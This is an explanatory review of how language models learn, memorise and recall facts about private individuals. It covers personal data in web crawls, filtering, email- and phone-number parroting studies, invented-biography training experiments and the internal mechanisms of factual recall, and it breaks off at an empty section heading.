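# What Language Models Know About Private Individuals, and How Reliably They Recall It

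## What it means for a model to know a person

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Developers train them on very large collections of text, most of it copied from the web. That text mentions many people who are not famous, such as staff on an employer's website, authors of theses, runners in race results, and witnesses in local news reports. A chatbot can later repeat some of these details without looking anything up. Other answers are false, or are guesses that happen to be right.

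*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) splits personal data into associations of a person, a property and a value, such as a certain woman, her occupation and "hydrologist". An association counts as known if the model has learned it well enough to reproduce it. A model may know one association about a person and none of the others.

### How text about people enters a model

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." At first, the model's predictions are almost random. Training compares each predicted token (a word or piece of a word) with the one that followed in the text, then slightly adjusts the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that hold whatever it has learned.

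Models train on sentences about people in the same way. If a page describes a woman as a hydrologist, the adjustment makes "hydrologist" slightly more probable the next time her name comes up, but nobody enters her occupation in a database. A single adjustment among so many may leave no usable trace, so it matters how many mentions (appearances in the training text) a person has.

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token over the whole collection. Most of the text comes from web crawls, which are automated bulk copies of web pages. Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes such copies, included 2.16 billion pages in its October 2026 release. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose pretraining mixture holds 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. Common Crawl pages make up about 76% of that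 mixture by weight, according to *SwaFlow* (2026), a study that reuses it.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text but makes a poor assistant. Developers make it a better one in later stages, called post-training, by training it on example answers and then rewarding the kinds of answer they prefer. Post-training also affects when a chatbot declines to answer. For example, OpenAI trains its models to avoid responding to requests for private or sensitive information about individuals.

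OpenAI also states that its models do not keep copies of their training data. This is right in that the weights contain no documents that anyone could open, but a model may still be able to reproduce a passage. OpenAI removes duplicate pages from its training text to reduce the risk of repetition, which would have little point if models could not repeat that text.

### Private by degrees

OpenAI says on its consumer privacy page that its models are built to learn about the world, "not about private individuals". Training text doesn't clearly separate private people from public ones. The most private people have no web presence, and a model trained on web text can't learn, for example, the birthday of a retired bus driver whose name has never appeared on a public page.

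Further along is a person with a thin, scattered record. Katrin Hollerbeck is an invented example, with five mentions on five pages:

- The staff page of a county water authority lists her as a hydrologist and gives her email address.
- A CV on a university server gives her birth date, 14 March 1983, and the subject of her doctoral thesis.
- A local newspaper reports in 2016 that her heather honey won a prize.
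- The same newspaper reports in 2021 that she traced solvent in a stream to a dry-cleaning firm, and that a court fined the owner.
- The results of a ten-kilometre race in the county list a "K. Hollerbeck", with a time of 52 minutes.

Hollerbeck belongs to the long tail, the many people and facts that each appear only a few times in the training text. A minor public figure, such as the mayor of a mid-sized town, might have several hundred mentions, many repeating the same few facts in different words.

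*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) scores such differences from 0 to 1. A person's score is the share of 36 models that can state a specific, correct fact about that person from their weights. Working researchers averaged 0.40, while the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun both scored 1.00. The scale measures presence in training text, which is not quite the same as being public, so a family doctor known across a whole district could score near zero.

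### Four routes to a true answer

Suppose a chatbot says something true about Hollerbeck. There are four ways this can come about.

Recall matters most here. It means producing a true fact about a specific person from the weights, without search and without the fact being in the prompt (the text the model receives before it answers). For example, a user asks what Hollerbeck won a prize for, and the model answers "heather honey". It can do so even if the question doesn't resemble anything in the newspaper.

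Verbatim memorisation is narrower, and means that the model repeats a string from its training text exactly. For example, a tester types in the lines just before Hollerbeck's email address on the staff page, and the model continues with the address. The same model may fail when someone asks for the address directly. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowing that Paris is the capital of France from memorising one exact sentence that says so. The wording of the training text affects whether a model acquires knowledge or memorises the text. In *Hubble* (2025), models trained on paraphrases of personal details could answer new questions about those details. With many repetitions, the 8-billion-weight model trained on paraphrases also did better than one trained on exact copies when given only a name.

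Name-based inference means guessing a trait from a name, which a model can do without having seen any mention of the person. "Katrin" suggests a woman and "Hollerbeck" a German speaker, and both guesses happen to be true. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) gives the similar example of a model inferring that someone with a Portuguese surname speaks Portuguese.

A model can also draw on retrieval, which means fetching documents, usually by web search, and placing them in the prompt before the model answers. If the chatbot finds the 2016 newspaper item and reports the honey prize, the fact came from that item, and the model's weights may hold nothing about Hollerbeck.

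*Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) notes that an answer alone does not show how the model reached it, even with search switched off, and that a model can combine indirect clues. For example, the staff page and the race results both point to the same county, so a model might correctly say that Hollerbeck lives there although no page gives her address.

### Telling the routes apart

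A tester can change one condition at a time and check whether the true answer survives. Each route leaves a different pattern.

| Route | Search switched off | Invented name in place of the real one | Question in new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Survives | Disappears | Survives |
| Verbatim memorisation | Survives | Disappears | Usually disappears |
| Name-based inference | Survives | Survives, if the name carries the same cues | Survives |
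| Retrieval | Disappears | Disappears | Usually survives |

The tester must switch search off and keep the fact being tested out of the prompt. The second is harder because a name alone may belong to several people, so the prompt must include details that identify the right one. Li and Shi gave each model the person's role, employer and field, and gave no credit for answers that followed from those details, such as "Hollerbeck studies water."

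The invented name serves as a control. Staufer and Morehouse made 100 of them by recombining common first names and surnames and discarding combinations that overlapped with real people. If a model attributes German to an invented Katrin Wiesenbrandt as readily as to Katrin Hollerbeck, the answer owes nothing to Hollerbeck's five pages. A simpler baseline replaces the name with "This person". For eye colour, the comparison is:

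log P("brown" | "Katrin Hollerbeck's eye colour is") − log P("brown" | "This person's eye colour is")

Here P is the probability the model gives to the word when it follows the text to the right of the vertical bar. A result above zero means the name made "brown" more likely. The increase could come from something the model learned about Hollerbeck or from something German names suggest, so the invented names are still needed to distinguish the two.

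Stronger evidence comes from a fact that nobody could guess. Staufer and colleagues point out that the chance of guessing a full birth date at random is less than 1 in 35,000. If a model with search off gives 14 March 1983 for Hollerbeck, it almost certainly learned the date from her CV. Li and Shi use a second model as a judge, which credits only specific, non-guessable facts about the right person. Under that rule, scores for invented people were 0.02 or less. Li and Shi also ask an open question ("Tell me what you know about..."), because a model that had learned only about the honey prize would fail a test of birthdays.

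Some strings that look unguessable can be guessed. Many employers build email addresses from names, so a model can assemble Hollerbeck's address without ever having processed the staff page. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure how much of an answer the prompt already gives away. Their basic measure is the length of the longest run of characters that the prompt and the answer share, divided by the length of the answer. Many of the phone numbers that their models seemed to remember followed prompts that already contained most of the digits, for instance in a fax number that differed by one or two digits. When there was little overlap, the models almost never gave the right answer in any of the 32 languages tested. The models had at most 13 billion weights, so the result may not hold for much larger ones, but checking for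 overlap is worthwhile with models of any size.

### Right answers that show very little

Suppose 70% of the people in a group have brown eyes and the rest have blue. This 70% is the base rate, the frequency of the trait in the group. A program that always prints "brown" is right 70% of the time. A model that is right 75% of the time on the same group is only 5 percentage points better, so reporting its accuracy as 75% without the base rate would be misleading.

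Zucchet and colleagues turn this idea into an exact baseline. They score a model by its loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the true value. A model that has learned how common each value is, and nothing about individuals, can at best bring its average loss down to the entropy of the values:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of people with value v, and the sum runs over all values. A model with a loss below H must have learned something about particular people. For the eye colours above, H is about 0.88 bits. For month of birth, if all twelve months are equally common, it is 3.6 bits, and for a full date of birth with 35,000 possibilities it is about 15 bits. The higher H is, the less likely a model is to get the value right by luck. In experiments with invented biographies, models learned the overall frequencies before facts about individuals.

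Large commercial models also give default answers. Across eight models, Staufer and Morehouse found recurring answers such as "male" for sex, "+1" for a phone number and "ambidextrous" for handedness. The models gave some of these answers with high confidence even though they are usually wrong. Other defaults are nearly always right. For the number of people someone has killed, the models answered 0 in about 80% of cases, which is correct for Katrin Hollerbeck and almost everyone else.

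One useful check is to score only the people with the less common value of a trait. A program that always prints "brown" gets every blue-eyed person wrong, so a model that gets them right must be doing something else. That still doesn't establish recall, because the model may have guessed blue eyes from a Scandinavian name. This ambiguity matters for the audit in which Staufer and Morehouse tested GPT-4o on 303 ordinary Europeans.

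### False answers and no answer

If a chatbot states that Hollerbeck was born in June 1979 and studied in Vienna, it has produced a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact, even though the details may fit her career. Zucchet and colleagues observed that their models began making overconfident predictions about people absent from the training text as soon as the models started to learn facts about individuals. This suggests that learning more facts does not by itself make a model better at detecting the limits of its knowledge.

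Conflation is the attachment of facts about one person to another. A chatbot might report that a court fined Hollerbeck for polluting a stream, when the court actually fined the owner of the dry-cleaning firm, who is named in the same article. A chatbot can also confuse two people who share a name, particularly if one of them is famous. Both kinds of mix-up have happened to real people. Conflation can be worse for the person than a random invention, because a reader who checks will find a genuine court case.

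The third possibility is abstention, where the model answers that it does not know. This is often the best available answer for someone with Hollerbeck's thin record, but it is hard to interpret. The model may hold nothing about her, or post-training may have taught it to decline questions about private people regardless of what its weights contain. Li and Shi invite the reply "unknown" in their question and score it zero, the same as a hallucination or a biography of the wrong person, but they record refusals separately. A low score alone therefore does not show whether the model abstained or gave false information about a person.

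Hollerbeck's five mentions raise several questions, which the cases cover. Some are about how often web crawls hold details like hers, how often models repeat them, and whether a model can connect a CV with a newspaper item when no single page contains both. Others are about how many mentions a model needs for recall and whether the amount of other text around them matters. The remaining cases concern which names current models recognise, how much a chatbot gets right about ordinary people, and why it sometimes invents a birthday or gives someone another person's history.

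## Personal details in web crawls, and how often models repeat them

Web crawls contain many real CVs. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) searched for them in CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images that developers use to train models that relate pictures to words. Its makers took the image links and captions from Common Crawl snapshots dating from 2014 to 2022. A language model trained only on text would learn nothing from a picture of a CV, but the audit is still relevant to language models because most of their pretraining text comes from the same crawls and people also post CVs as ordinary web pages.

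### Real CVs in a scraped dataset

The team took a random 0.1% of CommonPool, or 12.8 million samples, and used software to read any text inside the images. They searched that text for terms such as "resume", "curriculum vitae" and "cover letter" and found 3,770 samples, of which 3,634 downloaded successfully. They checked these by hand and discarded illegible images and obviously fake applicants, which left 805 documents. For each document, they looked for a LinkedIn profile or news report with the same name and at least three matching details, such as a job title, city or graduation year, and found a match for 168.

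This check excludes templates with made-up names, but also real people who have no public profile. The team estimates that 136,000 to 200,000 documents in the full dataset would pass, and regards this as a lower bound on the number of real CVs.

Most of the 168 CVs gave a phone number, an email address, an education history and a physical address. Of the 112 with a physical address, 11 explicitly identified it as a home address and 6 as a workplace. Many also had a photograph or a date and place of birth, and a few gave passport or driving licence numbers. Some applicants stated their religion, marital status, disability or criminal record. The CVs also disclosed details about other people, including referees' contact details, a father's name and children's dates of birth.

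Twenty of the CVs appeared on more than one image-hosting site. Copies like these add to a person's mentions without them doing anything, and stay online even if they delete the original.

### Contact details in text collections

For text, a useful baseline comes from Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's in My Big Data?*, who examined ten collections that developers had used to train models. They searched for strings with the form of an email address or phone number, then checked 100 random matches of each kind by hand to estimate how many were genuine. Their estimates for five of the collections were:

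| Collection | Tokens | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 154 billion | 7.6 million | 19.7 million |
| The Pile | 286 billion | 19.8 million | 38 million |
| OSCAR | 476 billion | 62.8 million | 107 million |
| RedPajama | 1.02 trillion | 35.2 million | 70.2 million |
| mC4-en | 2.70 trillion | 201 million | 4 billion |

These figures count appearances, so they don't show how many people the collections expose. About half of RedPajama's documents are duplicates, and a company's sales address may appear on thousands of pages. C4 includes pages from a reverse phone lookup site that uses the same template for each number.

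The phone figures are also much less certain than the email figures. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) used stricter rules to recount the email addresses and phone numbers in the Pile. They estimated 12.6 million email addresses, not far from the earlier figure, but only about 0.3 million US and Canadian phone numbers, less than a hundredth of the earlier phone figure. When they checked matches from the older patterns by hand, almost none of the supposed phone numbers were real. Many other things have ten digits, such as part numbers and book numbers. For example, programmers often use 2147483647, the largest value of a common integer type, and it begins with a Dallas area code. The stricter rules may miss some real numbers, but the team measured only how many of their matches were genuine.

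### What filters remove and what they leave

Developers can remove contact details before training. They usually search for patterns, such as a run of letters followed by an @ sign and a domain like "example.org". In *Dolma* (2024), Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues describe using this method to find email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on the internet) in an English collection of three trillion tokens. Detectors based on trained models can find a wider range of details, but the team judged them impractical at that scale.

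The team replaced each match with a placeholder on web pages with up to five matches (0.02% of documents) and removed pages with more than five (a further 0.001%).

These rules would change only one of Hollerbeck's five pages, the staff page. If hers is the only email address on it, the filter replaces the address with a placeholder and keeps her name, employer and occupation. If the page lists twenty colleagues with their email addresses, the filter removes the whole page. In both cases, it leaves her birth date, thesis, honey prize, court case and race time in place, because none of them looks like an email address, phone number or IP address.

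Pattern matching can work well on the details it targets. FineWeb-2, which covers more than 1,000 languages, replaces email addresses and public IP addresses with placeholders. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) found placeholders in 3.74% of a sample of its Slovak documents and surviving email addresses in only 0.009%. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a model that uses FineWeb-2 data in five other languages, warns that names and phone numbers may remain.

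The share of documents masked is nearly 200 times as high in the Slovak data as in Dolma. Dolma's 0.02% also looks low next to C4, where Elazar and colleagues' count works out to about one email address per 48 documents. Either Dolma's patterns missed many addresses or the published shares measure different things.

Other developers give fewer details about what they remove. According to Soldaini and colleagues, Meta said it had left certain websites with a lot of personal information out of the training text for its Llama 2 model, but didn't name the sites.

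Removing names as well would protect people like Hollerbeck much better, but no pattern describes every name, so the filter would have to interpret the surrounding text. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, tested whether language models can do this. They collected more than 12,000 real names that each differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. One is the surname Adomite, which resembles the mineral adamite. They put each name into two-sentence passages that could be about either a person or a thing, such as a report of finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site.

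Most of the 12 models recognised nearly all of a comparison set of 200 common American first names, but missed roughly 20 to 40% of the ambiguous names. Names resembling minerals were the hardest, and GPT-5 identified only 12% of them as people. The test passages were deliberately difficult, and human volunteers also misclassified about a third of the ambiguous names they read. The miss rate on ordinary web text would probably be lower.

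Newer models have also narrowed the gap. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash, which the team tested after the paper's acceptance, found 92 to 93% of the ambiguous names. Cost may now be the larger obstacle, since a developer would have to run such a model over trillions of tokens. Deleting every name would also remove information about public figures that a model should know.

### Continuing a passage and answering from a name

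A model doesn't necessarily repeat a personal detail from its training text. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (Huang, Shao and Chang, 2022) was an early study of how often this happens. It used emails from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The Pile includes a public archive of more than 600,000 of these emails. The researchers matched 3,238 email addresses in the archive to their owners' names, then tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They left out Enron's own addresses because these followed an obvious pattern that a model could apply to any name.

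The study tested verbatim memorisation and association separately, which earlier work had not done. In the memorisation test, the model was given the text before each address, and in the association test it had to produce the address from the owner's name. Association is the greater danger to a particular person, because a stranger who wants Hollerbeck's address probably knows her name, while anyone who has the text before the address can usually read the address too.

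The models were much better at recalling email addresses when continuing the original text than when given only a name. The largest model, with 2.7 billion weights, produced 285 addresses correctly (8.80%) after 200 tokens of original text and 5.47% after 50 tokens. The smallest model never exceeded 1.11%. Given a name without the part of the address after the @ sign, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 1.24%. The best result came from a prompt formatted like the emails, while plainly worded requests produced at most one correct address out of 3,238.

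Even the 8.80% includes addresses that the model could have guessed. Of the 285 correct answers, 243 followed standard ways of building an address from a name, and the other 42 make up only 1.3% of the full set. When the prompt supplied the domain and several examples from it, accuracy rose to 37%, but a simple program that copied the naming pattern scored 47%. Still, some of the successes did depend on training, since the prompt that had scored 1.24% scored only 0.19% on addresses that were absent from the training text.

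A follow-up study, *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), tested whether larger models would link names to personal details more often. It used models with up to 20 billion weights and added phone numbers. Given the owner's name and the most effective prompts, the largest model produced about 3% of email addresses and 1% of phone numbers. It did better when the name and the detail had appeared often and close together in its training data. With plain requests, it produced at most one correct email address out of 3,294.

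### How often models parrot contact details

Subramani, Ghate and Diab also tested continuation, with more kinds of contact detail and a wider range of model sizes. They call exact repetition "parroting". They collected 483 hand-checked email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers from the Pile and tested six models from Pythia, a family of open models trained on that collection. Each model received up to 80 tokens of the text before a detail and generated a continuation, always choosing the most probable next token. The largest model repeated 13.6% of the details exactly and the smallest 2.7%.

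| Model size (weights) | Email addresses | IP addresses | Phone numbers | Phone numbers with +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.34% | 4.72% | 1.64% | 1.23% |
| 410 million | 8.41% | 7.09% | 4.92% | 2.47% |
| 1 billion | 12.62% | 7.87% | 3.28% | 1.23% |
| 1.4 billion | 16.36% | 11.81% | 3.28% | 1.23% |
| 2.8 billion | 19.63% | 14.17% | 1.64% | 1.23% |
| 6.9 billion | 19.63% | 14.17% | 3.28% | 4.94% |

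The increase with model size comes from email and IP addresses, and their rate stops rising at 2.8 billion weights. The models repeated too few phone numbers to show a trend. The percentages imply that the largest model repeated two of the 61 phone numbers without a country code and four of the 81 with one.

The effect of training length on memorisation is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports that memorisation increases with more pretraining, but in the results the average similarity between the model's output and the true string stays level from step 70,000 to the end of training at step 143,000.

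It is a little surprising that scores stay level after step 70,000, because Pythia trains for roughly one pass through the Pile and about half of the text is still to come at that point. If the models had memorised each address from a single page, scores should have kept climbing. A level score fits better with addresses that recur throughout the collection, or that a model can work out from the preceding text.

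Luo and colleagues found far lower rates in their multilingual tests. Their largest model repeated 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers when given 100 tokens of the original text before them. When it got an email address right, the preceding text contained a run of characters covering 90% of the address on average, compared with 50% when it got one wrong. Given the owner's name instead of the original passage, the model produced only 0.06% of email addresses.

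The choice of text probably explains part of the difference from the Pythia results. More than 60% of documents in the Pile are duplicates, partly because its makers deliberately repeated some sources, and repeated text is easier to memorise. Subramani and colleagues also drew their sample from five categories of source, so their 13.6% isn't an estimate for the Pile as a whole. Luo and colleagues kept only passages that contained exactly one person's name, an email address and a phone number. That is closer to the situation of someone like Hollerbeck, so the lower rates are probably a better guide to how often models would repeat her details.

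These percentages don't apply directly to current chatbots. Researchers use open models because they can confirm that a string was in the training text, but these models are small by commercial standards and trained on less text. *Hubble* used at most 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3. Larger models trained on more text could repeat personal details more often. But post-training teaches chatbots to decline many requests for such details, and GPT-4o failed to produce ordinary users' phone numbers when Staufer and Morehouse tested it.

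### Why exact strings differ from other facts

A phone number is right only if every digit is right. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each digit right, independently of the others, its chance of getting all ten right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If all ten-digit numbers were equally likely, the number would carry about 33 bits of information, more than twice the 15 bits of a full date of birth.

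Some parts of a string are easier for a model to guess than others. For phone numbers without a country code, the largest Pythia model repeated the area code in about 20% of cases but the whole number in only 3%. An area code corresponds to a place, which the page may well mention, but little on the page helps with the remaining seven digits. Email addresses built from names are easier to guess, which helps explain why models repeat them more often than phone numbers.

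Many other facts can be worded in different ways. One newspaper might report that Hollerbeck "won first prize for her heather honey" and another that judges had praised "the hydrologist's honey". A model could learn about the prize from either sentence, and its answer would be correct in any reasonable wording. Her email address has only one correct form, so the paraphrasing that helped the *Hubble* models can't help a model learn it.

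Pattern-based filters therefore remove a kind of detail that models seldom connect to a name anyway. They leave in facts about prizes, jobs and court cases, which a model can learn from many different sentences.

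## Invented biographies: how a model stores and retrieves facts about a person

A model trained on a newspaper's account of Hollerbeck's honey prize may still fail to answer a question about the prize. It is hard to find out why by studying real people. If a chatbot correctly says where Abraham Lincoln was born, it may have learned this from a biography or memorised the answer from a quiz page with the same question. Nobody can find every mention of Lincoln in trillions of tokens, let alone change them and retrain the model.

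Researchers can generate biographies of invented people and train a small model only on those, so they control every fact and how often it is repeated. They can then change one condition, such as the number of ways each fact is worded, and train another model to measure the effect.

### A population of 100,000

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, created a dataset that several later studies have adapted. It contains 100,000 people, each with a unique full name and six attributes. A program picks the values of five attributes at random, such as one of 300 universities and one of 263 employers. The sixth, city of work, follows from the employer. The five random choices are independent, so a model can't work out someone's university from her birthplace or name.

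Each attribute has about 50 sentence templates. Here are two wordings for one of the invented people, Anya Briar Forger:

| Attribute | One wording | Another wording |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | was born on October 2, 1996 | came into this world on October 2, 1996 |
| Birth city | spent her early years in Princeton, NJ | originated from Princeton, NJ |
| University | received mentorship and guidance from faculty members at Massachusetts Institute of Technology | pursued advanced coursework at Massachusetts Institute of Technology |
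| Subject | completed her education with a focus on Communications | dedicated her studies to Communications |
| Employer | had a professional role at Meta Platforms | developed her career at Meta Platforms |
| City of work | was employed in Menlo Park, CA | gained work experience in Menlo Park, CA |

In the simplest version, each person has one biography of six sentences, which follow the order of the table. The full name appears only in the first sentence, and the others use a pronoun. In a more natural version, the language model Llama wrote the biographies.

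The researchers trained a model with 124 million weights on the biographies. They then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, with questions and answers about half of the people. One question was "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" Finally, they asked the same questions about the other half, whose answers the model had seen only in the biographies.

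### One wording and five

After training on one biography per person, the model could continue the biographies, predicting the first token of each attribute with more than 99% accuracy. But it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half of the people. After training on five biographies per person, each with new wording and a new sentence order, it correctly answered 96.6%.

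| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One wording, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One wording, one random order | 4.4% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, random order | 96.6% |

Even 9.7% overstates what the first model could recall. The score is an average over six attributes, and 5.5 of the 9.7 points come from birth dates, 33% of which the model got right. Always answering "New York" for the city of work would be right 13.7% of the time, which would add another 2.3 points.

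Even after 1,350 passes through the biographies, a model with 682 million weights answered almost none of the questions. The models in the table all trained for the same number of steps, so the one with five biographies per person processed each version only about a fifth as often as the first model processed its single version. The improvement therefore came from variety in the biographies. Varying the sentence order helped more than varying the wording, since five random orders of the same sentences gave 70% and five wordings in a fixed order gave 41%.

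### Facts stored in the wrong place

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out what the first model had stored. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict an attribute from the numbers inside the model at one point in the text. If it can predict the attribute from the numbers immediately after the person's name, the model has connected the attribute to the name.

In the one-wording model, a probe applied at earlier points in the biography predicted the employer correctly only about 2% of the time, compared with 1.5% for guessing. At the word just before the employer, its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned something like "someone born on October 2, 1996 who studied communications at MIT works for Meta". That is enough to continue the biography, but not to answer a question about Forger's employer that gives only her name. Birth dates were a partial exception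 because they always came straight after the name.

When the sentences come in random order, only the name reliably precedes every fact. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probes predicted all six attributes with nearly 100% accuracy before any of them had appeared in the text.

A fixed order can still interfere with recall in text that is otherwise varied. In one test, the employer always came before the city of work, while the rest of the order changed. The probes predicted the city much better once the employer had appeared. If Hollerbeck's CV always gives her thesis subject after her birth date, a model might likewise connect the subject to the date and fail to produce it in response to her name.

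### How celebrities helped everyone else

Most private individuals don't have five differently worded biographies online. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore tested whether well-documented people could make facts about others easier to recall. They added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, and left the original 100,000 people with one biography each. They fine-tuned the model only on questions about celebrities.

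Accuracy on questions about the ordinary people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies had not changed. With the biographies that Llama wrote, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Probes showed that the model now attached more of the ordinary people's facts directly to their names.

The effect was weaker when the two groups' biographies differed in form, for example when only the ordinary people's sentences came in a fixed order. The model still answered the questions poorly when the added text came from Wikipedia and books instead of celebrity biographies, even though Wikipedia covers many famous people. Hollerbeck's staff page and race result don't look much like a typical celebrity biography, so she might benefit less than the ordinary people in this experiment.

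Those people were also much better documented than she is. Their biographies made up a sixth of the collection, so if this training run was as long as the others, the model processed each one about 90 times. High repetition is common in this kind of research. A later part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), uses the biographies to compare model designs and presents each person 100 times, with newly chosen sentences each time.

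### Recall step by step

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The model holds a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to it:

x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ − 1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here x(i, ℓ) is the list for token i after layer ℓ. The term a comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term m comes from a feed-forward network, which works on one token's list at a time.

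Suppose a model has learned about the honey prize and the prompt is "Katrin Hollerbeck won a prize for her". Recall then works roughly as follows:

1. Attention in the first layers gathers the tokens of the name at the last name token. "Katrin" alone could be any of thousands of women, so the model needs the combination.
2. Feed-forward networks in early and middle layers look up facts that go with the name and add them at the last name token. These might include Hollerbeck's occupation and employer as well as the honey.
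3. Attention carries the rest of the prompt, "won a prize for her", to the final token.
4. Attention in later layers picks the matching fact from the last name token, and the model predicts "heather".

Much of the evidence comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). Geva, Bastings and colleagues disabled connections inside two models with 1.5 and 6 billion weights. When they blocked attention from the prompt's final token to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the model's answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35 to 45%, mainly in earlier layers. At the final token of the name, they found many related words at once, including "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired" for the American footballer Joe Montana. They studied only questions that the models answered correctly,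 and observed the extraction in step 4 in about 70% of those.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced how a model retrieves facts about people, using the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model and 1,500 athletes whose sports it could name. The first two layers combined the name tokens, and the feed-forward networks in the next five did most of the lookup. After those layers, a probe could identify the correct sport for about 90% of the athletes, although the main extraction step came much later, at layer 16. The lookup also worked when the prompt contained only a name, so a model seems to retrieve facts about a person whenever the name appears, before it has processed any question.

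This explains why the model trained on one wording of each biography failed. A question about Forger's employer triggers a lookup at the end of her name, but the model had tied the employer to later sentences in her biography.

The details differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early feed-forward networks are important in GPT-style models, but found that facts are more concentrated in attention in Qwen-based models. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the sequence above as the standard account, and cites newer findings that several mechanisms contribute to an answer and that their contributions add together.

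### How recall develops during training

Zucchet and colleagues studied when this ability appears. They adapted the biographies so that every sentence contains the full name, and generated a new biography each time a person came up. For each person, they held back some sentence templates and used those to test the model, so it couldn't succeed by repeating a memorised sentence. Their standard experiment used 64,000 people and a model with 44 million weights. Learning had three phases:

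- The model quickly learns how common each attribute value is, and its loss falls to the entropy baseline H.
- The loss stays at H for a while, which the researchers call a plateau.
- The loss drops below H as the model learns facts about individuals.

The plateau lengthens almost in proportion to the number of people. One likely reason is that the model has to process several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the facts belong to them, and each person comes up less often in a larger population.

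The attention steps needed for recall form during the plateau, even though the loss doesn't improve. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of a model that had finished the plateau into a new model from the start of its training, the new model had no plateau. Without such patterns, training spreads its corrections over irrelevant words instead of concentrating them on the name. *Facts in Stats* (2025), which used a simpler artificial dataset, reports similar stages of learning.

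In these experiments, everyone appeared equally often. The researchers then made some people more common than others, choosing person number i with a probability that follows

P(i) ∝ i^(−α)

Everyone appears equally often when α = 0, while at α = 1 the thousandth most common person appears a thousandth as often as the most common. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the thousandth person appears about 1/126 as often as the first. Frequent repetition of a few people helps the model develop recall sooner, and it can then apply the same mechanism to others. This may partly explain why celebrities helped in the earlier experiment.

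But unequal frequencies also slow learning after the plateau, because the rarest people seldom appear in the training text. Text about famous people may help the model learn to recall facts about someone like Hollerbeck, but it also takes up training steps that could have gone to text about her.

Changing the training mixture partway through can avoid some of this trade-off. A model trained first on a subset of people and then on all 128,000 reached 94.92% accuracy. Another model, trained on only 83,000 people throughout, learned nearly all of their facts, which amounts to 63.26% accuracy across the full population.

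When tested on 16,000 people absent from the training text, the model began giving overconfident answers shortly after the plateau, but it was less confident on average than it was about people it had trained on. Its confidence therefore partly indicates whether a person was in the training text, though a user may not be able to tell from a single answer.

### Adding people after pretraining

A developer might try to teach a trained model about new people by fine-tuning it on their biographies. When Zucchet and colleagues did this, accuracy on the original people collapsed within about a hundred steps, while the model learned about the new people much more slowly. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the lasting damage but did not prevent the initial drop.

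The attention patterns barely changed, so the model was still looking up facts the same way. The new facts seem to have disrupted the old ones in the feed-forward networks. The researchers reproduced the effect in a tiny network without attention.

Fine-tuning worked better for people the model had already encountered. In a population of 128,000 with 8,000 celebrities, the model initially got about 50% of the ordinary people's attributes right. Fine-tuning on those people raised accuracy to nearly 70%, without a sudden loss of other facts.

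Even when fine-tuning stores a fact, the model may be unable to use it in an answer. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of adding 10,000 invented people to existing models with 2.8 to 4 billion weights. In two-stage training, the models trained on all the biographies first and then on questions about half of the people. In mixed training, they trained on the same biographies and questions shuffled together. Both methods stored the biographies equally well, but models given mixed training scored more than 38 percentage points higher on questions about the other half of the people.

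The difference lay in how the models represented a fact internally. Recall usually succeeded when a question about someone's job produced nearly the same pattern of numbers in the model as the biography sentence that stated the job. In the Llama model, the patterns were this similar for 76% of people after mixed training, compared with 20% after two-stage training. The two-stage model also relied more on the whole preceding biography, which a question doesn't provide.

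Allen-Zhu and Li had found a similar advantage when they mixed questions into pretraining. Even when each person's biography appeared in only one wording, accuracy rose to 86.6% for people whose questions the model had never trained on. But questions and answers made up 80% of the training text in that experiment. They note that Llama took only 2% of its training tokens from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

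### Stored facts that large models fail to recall

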